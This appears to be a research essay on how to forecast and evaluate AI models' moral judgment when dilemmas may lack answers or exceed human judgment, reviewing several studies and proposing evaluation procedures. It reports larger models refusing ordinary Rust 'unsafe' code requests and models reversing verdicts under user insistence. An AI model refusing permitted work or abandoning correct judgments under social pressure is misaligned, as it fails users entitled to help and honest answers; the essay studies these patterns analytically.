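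Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because ten models give ten scores but leave eleven unknowns, the ten accuracies and q. A high score does limit q. If a model scores 0.90, q can't be much above 0.2. But this assumes that models match arbitrary labels no more often than chance, and the Moral Machine results suggest that they often beat chance. So researchers have to estimate q by examining the dilemmas themselves.

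### Calling every hard dilemma indeterminate

A cautious researcher might make the opposite mistake and discard every dilemma that divides human evaluators, even though some of those dilemmas have answers that the evaluators couldn't reach.

Suppose evaluators agree on 800 of 1,000 dilemmas and split on the other 200, of which 50 are indeterminate and 150 are beyond human judgment. A model gets 95% of the agreed dilemmas right but only 40% of the 150. A researcher who discards all 200 split dilemmas reports an accuracy of 95%, but the model's accuracy across all 950 dilemmas that have answers is about 86%. The reported figure leaves out 90 errors, which are the ones people are least able to catch for themselves.

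In Case A, for example, evaluators would probably split over which of two kidney exchange plans was fairer under the agreed rule. If a researcher concluded from the split that the question had no answer, a model could recommend a plan that ranked far below the best one and lose no marks.

### Distance from human preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kazuhiro Takemoto avoided reference labels and compared 75 model configurations with participants in the Moral Machine experiment. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

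Takemoto generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the age, number and species of those at risk and whether they were crossing legally. Models that wrote out extended reasoning got only the first 5,000 because they took longer. For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much changing it shifted a model's choices on average, for instance when a young person replaced an elderly one. Each model therefore had a profile of nine numbers, and its score was the straight-line distance between that profile and the human one, which came from 40 million decisions. If people's number for age were 0.5, a model's were 0.2 and the other eight matched, the distance would be 0.3.

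Larger models' judgments were closer to people's, but the distance shrank slowly with size. It was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. On this curve, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. The curve accounted for half of the variation between models, and the trend held when Takemoto controlled for model family and release date. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially the smaller models.

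This is good evidence that larger models resemble people more in how they weigh the nine factors. Takemoto acknowledges that the dilemmas have no objective ground truth, and that the human profile is an aggregate of mostly Western preferences, not a universal moral standard. But Takemoto also describes the result as a trend in "moral judgment capabilities", and a reader could easily take the curve as a forecast that larger models will judge better.

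That would follow only where human preferences are a guide to the correct answer. They may be a good guide to whether to save a person or a pet. But suppose morality permits a range of weightings between passengers and pedestrians. The human average is then just one of many acceptable weightings. Moving towards it makes a model more like people but no more accurate, and a model with a different acceptable weighting gets a worse score for no good reason.

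If the correct answer is beyond human judgment, the measure can even get worse as models improve. Suppose people in aggregate give social status a weight of 0.3 when it should count for nothing, and three successive models give it weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Each model is better than the last on this factor, but the distance from the weight people give falls from 0.3 to 0 and then rises back to 0.3. An observer relying on that distance would report progress followed by a decline.

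Majority labels fail in the same way, so the assumption behind the formula for M, that every determinate dilemma has a correct label, was too generous. Suppose the majority is wrong on 60% of a set of dilemmas, and that a model is equally likely to be right whether or not the majority is. A model that answers 60% of the dilemmas correctly will match 48% of the labels, while one that answers 90% correctly will match only 42%.

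Takemoto also found that larger models varied less in how much they differed from people. Takemoto suggests that larger models may be converging on a moral profile that reflects the whole range of their training data, or that they may simply be more consistent and predictable, without coming to share one set of values. Neither explanation would show that the models were getting closer to correct answers.

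*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rates the explanations that 13 models gave for their answers to six dilemmas. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52, but every model averaged between 5 and 6. These ratings don't show whether the verdicts were right, since two people can defend opposite verdicts with equally sophisticated reasons. Scores also have little room to keep rising with size, because the largest model with a listed size already scored 6.00.

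### Verdicts that change under pressure

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were not generally harder to talk out of their verdicts. We might expect them to be if they judged better. The team tested 23 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on scenes that experts had already labelled. After recording a model's first verdict, they tried to change it without changing what was morally at stake.

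The study used five methods to try to reverse the models' verdicts. The first two gave an invented cultural, historical or legal justification, either in the question or written across the image. The third added a tick or a cross to the image. The fourth forced the model's reply to begin with the opposite verdict. In the fifth, a simulated user insisted for up to five turns that the model was wrong. On average, the models reversed 40.3% of their verdicts. Text worked much better than pictures. User insistence reversed nearly 60% of verdicts, while ticks and crosses reversed only about 12%.

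The effect of model size depended on the model family. When the user kept disagreeing about scenes of personal morality, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters changed 71% of its verdicts and the one with 32 billion changed 89%. In the InternVL3 family, the rate fell with size, from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 14% at 38 billion. Newer models didn't reliably change fewer verdicts either. All these models were fairly small and well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor basis for a forecast. But the opposite trends in the two families are a good reason to distrust any single trend line for moral ability as a whole.

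Takemoto's result and this one are compatible. A profile of nine averages can stay the same while individual verdicts change, as long as the changes cancel out. A model could therefore closely match the human profile and still change its verdict whenever someone objected.

The mixture affects flip rates differently from agreement scores, because a flip rate compares a model's first and final verdicts and needs no reference label. If a scene has a determinate answer and only two verdicts are possible, a model that switches must have been wrong either before or after. So if every scene had an answer, a flip rate of 40% would mean that at least 20% of the model's first and final verdicts, taken together, were wrong. If the scene is indeterminate, neither verdict was correct, and the switch shows only that the model is easily led. That could still be a serious fault, but a forecaster shouldn't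 count it as the loss of a right answer.

Liu and colleagues found slightly more reversals in scenes about society than in scenes about personal morality. They suggest this is because social norms such as justice and authority are more abstract. The social scenes may also include more indeterminate cases, and flip rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Disagreement and gaps in the instructions

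AI companies publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. These documents can contradict themselves or leave cases out. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* by finding requests that models handled differently from one another.

Researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request was for a thrilling story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. The researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000 requests from more than 410,000. Twelve models from four companies responded, and another model rated how strongly each response favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The spread of the ratings measured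 how much the models disagreed. The responses diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, with three AI models as judges. A majority of judges found a problem with all five responses in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules may be at fault, and when the researchers read such cases they found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. One request concerned charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One response stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and both seemed to violate an instruction to be objective, though it isn't obvious what an objective answer would have been.

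So disagreement between models is useful for finding places where a specification needs work, but we shouldn't use it to find moral indeterminacy. A specification can leave out a case that has a good moral answer, or settle one that morality leaves open, as a city's 30-second limit would in Case B.

Models also disagree about requests with obvious answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. Despite the name, these are a standard part of the language and not a security threat. Smaller models helped, while larger ones refused. A researcher who set aside every contested request as indeterminate would have excused those refusals.

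The judges often disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses. One judge found a problem with 48% of responses, and the other two with about 36% each. The researchers checked these disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than carelessness. A forecaster who took reference labels from one judge could therefore get quite a different trend by switching to another.

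### Predicting how training on one value affects others

Researchers can forecast what a model will prioritise without saying what it ought to prioritise. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model to follow one value changes how well it follows others. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using two training methods. They tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions.

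Each effect is a fraction of the possible change. Suppose a model acted on kindness 40% of the time in the relevant scenarios. If training it on honesty raises this to 70%, the effect is 0.5, because the model gained 30 of the 60 percentage points available. If training lowers it to 10%, the effect is −0.75, because the model lost 30 of its 40 points. Calculating this for every pair gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns.

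The researchers wanted to predict the table before any of this training took place. They automatically compared the values' written descriptions, but the similarity between two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one value affected the other. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation any comparison of this type could have reached was about 0.89. A forecaster who assumes that similar-sounding values will rise and fall together is therefore likely to be wrong.

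These predictions avoid the false ceiling because no one scores the models against a correct moral verdict. But they don't show whether a change is for the better. Suppose training on honesty makes a model more willing to tell dying patients a painful truth. A forecaster could predict this without knowing what the patients should hear, but to call it an improvement, the forecaster would have to know whether those conversations have a right answer and whether the model has moved towards it.

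The same researchers also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. Models trained on values with more similar internal representations were better at keeping to those values after someone had inserted contrary statements into their responses (a correlation of 0.43). The forced openings in the vision-language study apply the same kind of pressure. The correlation suggests that forecasters who want to predict how firmly a model will hold to its verdicts should consider which values developers train together, as well as the model's size.

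### What happens when instructions run out

These forecasts matter more as companies give models more discretion. OpenAI revised its specification on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. They must also stay faithful to human intent and oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and it is exploring new ways to train them.

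When a rule covers a case, a tester can at least check whether the model followed the rule. Otherwise, the tester needs another reference label and will probably use people's verdicts. Training a model to match those verdicts teaches it to copy an arbitrary preference if the case is indeterminate, and may teach it a mistake if the case is beyond human judgment.

The examples in a specification may make a model's judgment more likely to appear to decline when it hasn't. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, a test built from similar examples would contain hardly any indeterminate dilemmas. Real users would bring many more, so the model's agreement with human labels would fall even if its judgment stayed just as good.

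A model can also decline to choose and pass the decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, the six models did this in 68% to 100% of the Moral Machine dilemmas, which the paper treats as appropriate uncertainty. That seems right for an indeterminate dilemma, because there is no correct answer for the person to miss, and they may care about making the choice themselves. But if the dilemma is beyond human judgment, the person will probably get it wrong, perhaps when the model could have got it right. There may still be good reasons to hand it over, such as keeping people in control of powerful systems. But a forecast that models will keep handing over hard dilemmas doesn't tell us how many mistakes this will cause unless we know how many of those dilemmas have answers.

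## Give human judges what they lack and see whether they still disagree

One way to sort dilemmas is to help the evaluators who disagree and see whether they still do. If a dilemma is beyond human judgment, they lack something, such as a fact, a calculation or enough time, and supplying it should bring their verdicts closer together. If the dilemma is morally indeterminate, no help can lead them to a correct answer, though it might still lead them to agree.

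### The procedure

1. Write out the case in full. Let evaluators answer that one option is better, that both are equally good, that both are wrong, that there is no answer, or that they can't tell.
2. Ask each evaluator, alone, for a verdict, a level of confidence and what they feel they are missing.
3. Divide the evaluators at random into groups and give each group one kind of help: the missing facts, more time, a calculation, an expert's explanation, or the best arguments on each side. Give one more group an unrelated task instead.
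4. Ask everyone again, still alone.
5. Add the other kinds of help one at a time, and measure again after each.

If evaluators got everything at once, researchers couldn't tell whether a fact or an argument had changed their judgments. The difference matters because someone with no opinion about the dilemma can check a fact or a calculation, but not whether an argument should have persuaded the evaluators.

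A simple measure of agreement is the chance that two evaluators picked at random give the same verdict. If a share p choose one option and the rest choose the other, the chance is p² + (1 − p)². A 55 to 45 split gives about 50%, and a 90 to 10 split gives 82%.

| Result after help | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators agree after getting facts or a calculation that others can check | The case has an answer they couldn't reach unaided | The help contained a hidden value judgment |
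| Evaluators agree after hearing an expert or an argument | The same, but less strongly | Deference or persuasion |
| Evaluators agree that the options are equally good, or both wrong | A determinate answer of that kind | They wanted to avoid choosing |
| Evaluators stay split | Very little by itself | The help was too weak, or there is no answer |
| Evaluators split further | Their earlier agreement depended on something they had missed | The help confused them |

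### What people mean when they won't choose

People decline to choose for several reasons, and only some of these concern whether there is an answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of young dependents, should get the only available kidney. Sixty people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. Over 15 questions, the second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

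Many of the people who flipped a coin were apparently leaning toward one patient and still preferred the coin. When people had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. When they could flip a coin instead, that patient got only 77%, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. The two figures should have matched if people flipped because they thought the patients had equal claims. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time had they been forced to choose.

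McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons. The patients may seem too similar, both may seem deserving, or each may be better in some respect. People may also be unwilling to "play god". Someone who thinks one patient has the stronger claim might still not want to be responsible for the other's death.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave the same kind of choice to nine AI models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind the best. The models rarely chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Four models never chose it at a low or a high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" made little difference.

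Even without a coin, the models varied little. People went against their group's majority in 17% of answers, whereas each model went against its own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6%. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. These models did start flipping coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

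Neither the people's hesitation nor the models' decisiveness shows whether these dilemmas have answers. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a university news report, Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people are often indecisive "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If so, giving them more facts about the patients won't help them decide. Researchers could instead tell evaluators that their answers won't decide anything, and see whether they still prefer a coin flip.

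Asking evaluators what they are unsure about also helps researchers decide what to give them. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) describes a questionnaire that separates doubt about facts from doubt about values. In a test with 402 people, making a scenario's information less certain mainly changed scores for factual doubt, while adding a conflict of values mainly changed scores for doubt about values. Each change also affected the other score somewhat, so a person who asks for more facts may partly be unsure about values.

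Theisen also found that most people didn't think of doubt about values as doubt about an objective fact. They mostly wanted to resolve it by learning about their own views. Giving people time to reflect may therefore not produce agreement. Two evaluators who spend a week clarifying their own values may end up disagreeing more, even if the question has a correct answer that neither was looking for.

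### How limited reasoning produces wrong verdicts

People who share the same values and know the same facts can still disagree because they can't think everything through. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat moral reasoning as a calculation on a limited budget. An evaluator has to decide how many people and relationships to keep track of, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to look, which they call depth. In their simplest model, the total cost is

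cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where b is the breadth, H is the number of steps, and α, β and p are constants. If p is 1 and most of the cost comes from looking ahead, an evaluator who keeps track of twice as many people can look only about half as far.

Their worked example is an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization at first but leave resentment that fades slowly. The scores below measure the community's welfare, and a score closer to zero is better.

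| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three people, which is worse in the long run. One who looks ten steps ahead will spare the connector. Too little breadth causes the same mistake, because a moderator who lumps the connector in with the extremists can't consider treating the connector differently.

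The example also shows why researchers shouldn't stop helping evaluators as soon as they agree. Panel members who all looked two steps ahead would agree on the wrong option. If some had started out looking only one step ahead and others had guessed, a little help could have produced that agreement, and only more help would reveal the mistake.

Kanwal and colleagues include a fixed formula for welfare in their model, so they assume from the start that there is a correct answer. The model explains how people could miss an answer in Case C but gives no reason to think there is one. They also cite experiments in which adults under mental load judged people more by outcomes and less by intentions, as young children tend to. This suggests that giving evaluators time and quiet can change their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they would agree more.

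### Case A and Case C with help

Suppose researchers run the procedure on both cases. All the numbers here are invented.

In Case A, evaluators compare two kidney exchange plans under Britain's rule, which puts effective two-way exchanges first. Each plan is a long list of who gives to whom. Plan 1 has 412 effective two-way exchanges and 1,130 transplants, while Plan 2 has 409 and 1,160, so Plan 1 ranks higher, but nobody can see this by glancing at the lists. In Case C, evaluators choose between restoring sight to 1,000 people and preventing 40 early deaths. Each row of the table describes a different group of 100 evaluators for each case.

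| Help | Case A: choose Plan 1 | Case C: choose restoring sight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 55 |
| Facts about the patients | 53 | 58 |
| A week to think | 59 | 54 |
| A calculation | 97 | 57 |
| An expert's explanation | 61 | 56 |
| Arguments on both sides | 50 | 53 |

With 100 people in a group, chance alone often moves a result by about five votes, so only the calculation in Case A has a clear effect. The evaluators lacked a count of the exchanges, and the calculation raises the chance that two of them agree from about 50% to 94%.

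The 97 evaluators may simply have trusted the software. Researchers can check this by giving another group a program with a deliberate error that favours Plan 2, then explaining the error afterwards. If 97 of those evaluators choose Plan 2, their agreement shows only that people believe programs. The count from the first group's program would still be right, but researchers would know this from recounting the exchanges, not from the evaluators.

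A calculation can't do the same job in Case C. Suppose each early death costs 30 years of life, and each person whose sight is restored keeps it for 20 years. The agency is comparing 1,200 years of life with 20,000 years of sight. If a program counts a year of blindness as equal to losing 0.2 of a year of life, restoring sight is worth 4,000 years of life and preventing the deaths is worth 1,200. If it uses 0.05, restoring sight is worth only 1,000 and preventing the deaths comes out ahead. Evaluators who saw only the final totals might well agree, but only because the programmer had already chosen the weight for them. The program can safely do the multiplication as long as it leaves the weight for the evaluators to set.

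The votes in Case C may also hide progress toward agreement. Researchers could ask each evaluator how many restorations of sight are worth as much as preventing one early death. Anyone who answers more than 25 should prefer preventing the deaths. Suppose the middle half of the answers run from 5 to 200 before the evaluators get any help, and from 20 to 32 once they know the facts. Even though the evaluators now agree much more closely on how the two outcomes compare, the vote could still be 55 to 45, because 25 lies inside both ranges.

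Researchers could then keep adding help and watch the range. If it kept shrinking towards a single number, that would be a reason to think there was a correct rate. If it stayed at 20 to 32 through several more rounds, every rate in the range might be acceptable, or all the evaluators might lack the same idea, which nobody had thought to supply.

### How much remaining disagreement should count

How far a failed attempt to produce agreement should change our minds depends on how likely the help was to work. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a case has a determinate answer and that it has none. Let s be the chance that the help produces agreement if there is an answer, and f the chance that it produces agreement if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the case has an answer becomes

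- (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − f)] if the evaluators still disagree
- s / (s + f) if they agree.

| Chance of agreement if there is an answer (s) | Chance of agreement if there is none (f) | Chance of an answer after disagreement | Chance of an answer after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 42% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |

With weak help, continued disagreement lowers the probability that the question has an answer only from 50% to 42%. Agreement is much better evidence that it has one, unless the help would have produced agreement anyway. In the last row, evaluators are equally likely to agree whether or not the question has an answer, so the researcher learns nothing from agreement or disagreement.

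In Case A, s is close to 1 for the software, because we know what evaluators lack and the software supplies it. In Case C, nobody knows what evaluators lack, or whether they lack anything, so any value we give s is little more than a guess. If five kinds of help failed in Case C, we would have reason to lower our estimate of the chance of a reachable answer, but not by much.

### One true label or a separate one for each person

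Statistical models can describe disagreement in two ways. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out both for people who label data for machine learning. One model assumes that each item has a single true label and that annotators sometimes miss it:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + the annotator's habits + passing lapses

The other gives each annotator a separate true label for the item, combining a shared interpretation with that person's stable departure from it. For instance, two people may always disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive because they have different standards. Each can still make a mistake, which here means giving a label they wouldn't stand by on reflection.

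We can't tell from the vote count which model is right. The 55 to 45 vote in Case C could come from mistakes about a correct answer, from different standards, or from different standards combined with slips. For example, if 56.25% of evaluators favour restoring sight by their own standards, and everyone has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong button, the expected share voting to restore it is 0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.1 = 0.55.

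All three predict the same vote, so asking 10,000 people instead of 100 wouldn't help. Asking the same people twice would help a little. If each answer is an independent attempt with a 45% chance of error, people will repeat their first answer only about half the time. If they differ only in their standards, they will always repeat it, or 82% of the time if they also slip 10% of the time. But someone who forgets about the burden on carers every time will also keep giving the same wrong answer, so repeating the question can identify random slips but can't distinguish a stable mistake from a different standard.

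Chew and colleagues propose a test in which annotators label items, explain their labels, and later judge whether one another's labels and explanations make sense. If approval depends mainly on the item, the annotators are probably aiming at one shared truth and finding some items hard. If it depends mainly on who wrote the label and who is judging it, they probably have different standards.

The researchers applied their framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had said whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and had reviewed the labels and explanations two months later. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they counted only labels that an annotator had given and later rejected, the rate hardly varied between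 items (0.05) but varied widely between annotators (1.19). So the definition of an error determined whether the items or the annotators seemed responsible.

In ethics, a good fit for the model with separate labels would show that people have stable but different moral standards, not that every standard is correct. Defenders and opponents of slavery disagreed consistently for generations, and each side approved of its own reasons. A model that gave each person a separate true label could have fitted their judgments very well, even though the defenders were wrong.

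### Ambiguous or merely unfamiliar

Researchers who build image recognition systems face a similar sorting problem. A system may be unsure about a photograph of a face because the expression is ambiguous, or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, try to separate the two by training five versions of the same model and comparing their predictions:

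total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

Suppose four models classify the expression on a face. If each gives a 50% chance of happiness and a 50% chance of surprise, all the uncertainty is within the individual predictions, and the face is probably ambiguous. If two give a 100% chance of happiness and two give a 100% chance of surprise, all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, and the image is probably unfamiliar. The average prediction is 50-50 in both cases, so a single confidence score would not distinguish them.

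Ten people had labelled each photograph, and uncertainty within the models had a correlation of 0.66 with how much those people disagreed. Disagreement between the models helped to detect damaged images, scoring 0.70 at the worst level of damage on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But disagreement between the models also had a correlation of 0.59 with human disagreement, so the separation was only partial. Still, at the same rate of rejecting unfamiliar images, the method kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single score did.

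Inoshita and Ueno could check their measure of ambiguity against human votes, which makes sense for faces because how people read an expression is close to what the system is supposed to predict. Human votes can't provide this check for moral dilemmas, since people split over Case A as well as Case B. The votes therefore can't show whether uncertainty within models is a sign that a dilemma is indeterminate, or whether disagreement between models is a sign that it is beyond the models' ability.

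The formula could therefore get both cases wrong. In Case A, five models without software for counting exchanges might each give each plan a 50% chance of ranking higher. They would all be equally unsure, so the formula would classify the case as ambiguous, although Plan 1 ranks higher. In Case B, models with different training might each be certain but disagree about whether it is permissible for the parent to look away for 40 seconds. The formula would then classify the case as unfamiliar, even if it has no determinate answer.

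### Agreement without reasons

Evaluators often change their minds when they learn what other people think, even if they hear no arguments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the person telling the story is at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and said how confident they were. Some then saw how the forum's users had split, some saw how certain each side was, some saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the disputes again.

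The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident.

| What participants saw | Judgments that weakened |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How the users had split | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the person was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the person was in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Among those who weren't already at maximum confidence, 25.9% kept their verdict and became more confident, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

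People seemed less likely to weaken a judgment when others on their side were certain of it. When participants in the majority saw both kinds of information, 4.0% of their judgments weakened if their side was at least as certain as the other, compared with 11.7% if it was less certain. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority with good reasons to hold out, but could also keep a mistaken group from being corrected. They don't claim that any of the revised judgments were better.

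This is a serious problem for using group discussion as help. People in a discussion hear arguments, but they also learn who is in the majority and how sure everyone is. Researchers can estimate the effect of this social information by adding a group that sees only the votes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that support for restoring sight rises from 55% to 75% after a discussion, and from 55% to 70% when people merely see that most others favour it. Most of the apparent effect of the discussion could then be conformity. The procedure also needs a group that gets no help, because about one judgment in 20 in the study weakened just from asking again.

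### Experts and debates between AI models

Moral philosophers have far more training and time than most evaluators, yet they still disagree about questions such as whether strict dilemmas exist and what makes Case B borderline. Their disagreement may not mean that these questions have no answers. Philosophers tend to write about open questions and stop writing about those they have settled, so their published disagreements make expertise look less effective than it is. They may also still lack the argument they need, despite all the time they have had.

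A small experiment suggests another problem with expert help. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how well AI models reason about moral dilemmas, using scoring criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, six experts argued for a randomly assigned conclusion in each of 30 dilemmas, and five others argued for the opposite conclusions. An AI judge gave the first group's best arguments an average score of 0.53 and the second group's 0.55, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

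This suggests that a competent expert can make a respectable case for either side, though it doesn't mean that both conclusions were equally good. The experts hadn't chosen their sides, and the criteria rewarded things like identifying the relevant considerations and weighing them clearly, regardless of the verdict. If every evaluator hears the same expert, they may all agree only because of which side that expert argued. Researchers should therefore have different evaluators hear experts who disagree with one another.

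A debate between AI models is meant to reduce this problem. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who couldn't have worked out the answer alone judges between them. The hope is that recognising a flaw an opponent points out is easier than finding it unaided. This could work well in Case A. If one model overstated the number of exchanges in Plan 2, the other could point to a cycle that the first had counted twice, and the judge could check it.

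In Case C, the models can correct each other's factual errors, but they will eventually have to argue about how much a year of sight is worth, and the judge has no way to check the answer. The more skilful debater may win by choosing vivid examples or hiding a weak step in a long argument. If the models learned from similar data, they may also share a false assumption that neither challenges. And if the rules require a winner, the judge must pick one even when there is no correct answer.

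Swapping the sides would expose some of this. If 78% of judges choose restoring sight when the stronger model argues for it, and 74% choose preventing deaths when the same model argues for that, the judges are agreeing with the better debater. If about 78% choose restoring sight both times, debating skill is a weaker explanation, and the case for restoring sight looks stronger. Researchers would still need to compare that result with the judges' verdicts before the debate, because people who already favoured restoring sight might have ignored the arguments.

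## Change the case slightly and see whether the verdict moves

Researchers can change the dilemma slightly and ask the judges again. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to either one should make it better than the other. A judge who is still torn after the improvement probably didn't see an exact tie before. Researchers can also change one number in a dilemma step by step to find where judges stop being sure of their verdict and where they become sure again.

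### The small-improvement argument

The evaluators in Case C had to pick a programme. Suppose we allow other answers, and some judges say that neither programme is better. We then offer them a slightly larger sight programme, which helps 1,010 people instead of 1,000. If they still say that neither is better, we can build an argument that Chang sets out in *Hard Choices*:

1. Restoring sight to 1,000 people is neither better nor worse than preventing 40 early deaths.
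2. Restoring sight to 1,010 people is better than restoring sight to 1,000.
3. Restoring sight to 1,010 people is not better than preventing 40 early deaths.
4. If 1,000 restorations and 40 prevented deaths were equally good, either could stand in for the other in any comparison. Line 2 would then mean that 1,010 restorations are better than preventing 40 deaths, which contradicts line 3. So they are not equally good.
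5. So restoring sight to 1,000 people is not better than preventing 40 deaths, not worse, and not equally good.

The economist and statistician Leonard Savage had used a similar idea in 1954 to test whether someone who won't choose is really indifferent. According to Chang, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa was the first to turn it into an argument about incomparability, in 1974.

All the lines have to compare the programmes in the same respect, such as how much good they do for patients. A nicer office for the agency's staff might make the larger package better in some sense, but judges would be right to ignore the office when comparing sight with life. Ten more people who can see is a relevant improvement, and hardly anyone would dispute line 2.

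Some philosophers dispute the step from line 3 to line 4. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that someone convinced that one of the three standard relations must always hold could accept the first three lines and conclude that the programmes are equally good after all. They would then have to deny that whatever is better than one of two equal things is better than the other. That seems hard to accept if "equal" means exactly equal. But people often use the word for things that are only about as good as each other, so researchers should tell judges which meaning they intend.

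### What happened when people took the test

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, gave the test to people recruited online. Some imagined choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist. Others, as a control, imagined choosing between two law firms, because the jobs were so alike. Everyone then saw the first option again with two extra holidays.

Of the 42 people who had said that neither the lawyer's nor the artist's career was better, 33 (79%) still said so after the improvement. Of the 92 who had said this about the two law firms, 9 (10%) did. In a second study, people compared going out with friends to doing sports, with a one-dollar improvement, and 60% of the undecided stayed undecided. So people seem to treat a hard choice differently from a tie.

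The results are less clear when we check line 2. Only 20 of the 33 people who stayed undecided about the careers said that a lawyer's career with two extra holidays was better than the same career without them. The other 13 may not have cared about two holidays, or may have stopped paying attention. Either way, they hadn't accepted all the premises, so fewer than half of the original 42 people had. In the study of friends and sports, 71% of those who stayed undecided agreed that the improved option was better than the original.

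The form also had no suitable answer for people who thought one career was better but couldn't work out which. They could say only that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse, and would probably have ticked the third answer. Messerli and Reuter considered this possibility, but thought it implausible that most people would still be unable to identify their preference after the improvement.

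Whether it is implausible depends on how large the improvement is compared with the person's uncertainty. Suppose a judge in Case C believes there is a correct exchange rate between restoring sight and preventing deaths, and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 40 restorations per death prevented. Preventing 40 deaths is better than 1,000 restorations if the rate is above 25, which the judge thinks is 60% likely. With 1,010 restorations, the rate has to be above 25.25, which the judge thinks is 59% likely, so the improvement barely changes how unsure the judge is.

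### Torn between options that have a ranking

Case A shows how badly the argument can go wrong when the difficulty comes from ignorance. In the kidney exchange, Plan 1 ranks above Plan 2 because it has three more effective two-way exchanges, but nobody can see this from the lists. If we improve Plan 2 by adding one exchange, judges without software will be as torn as before, and Plan 1 will still rank higher. They would also stay torn if the two plans had started out equal, because one more exchange in a list of hundreds is just as hard to spot.

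So a judge's indecision rules out equality only if the judge is right that the improved option is not better. A judge who just can't tell has accepted neither line 1 nor line 3. Donald Regan, whose view Raleigh describes, thinks a rational person facing a hard choice should only ever report being unable to tell. If he is right, a rational judge would never accept the lines the argument needs.

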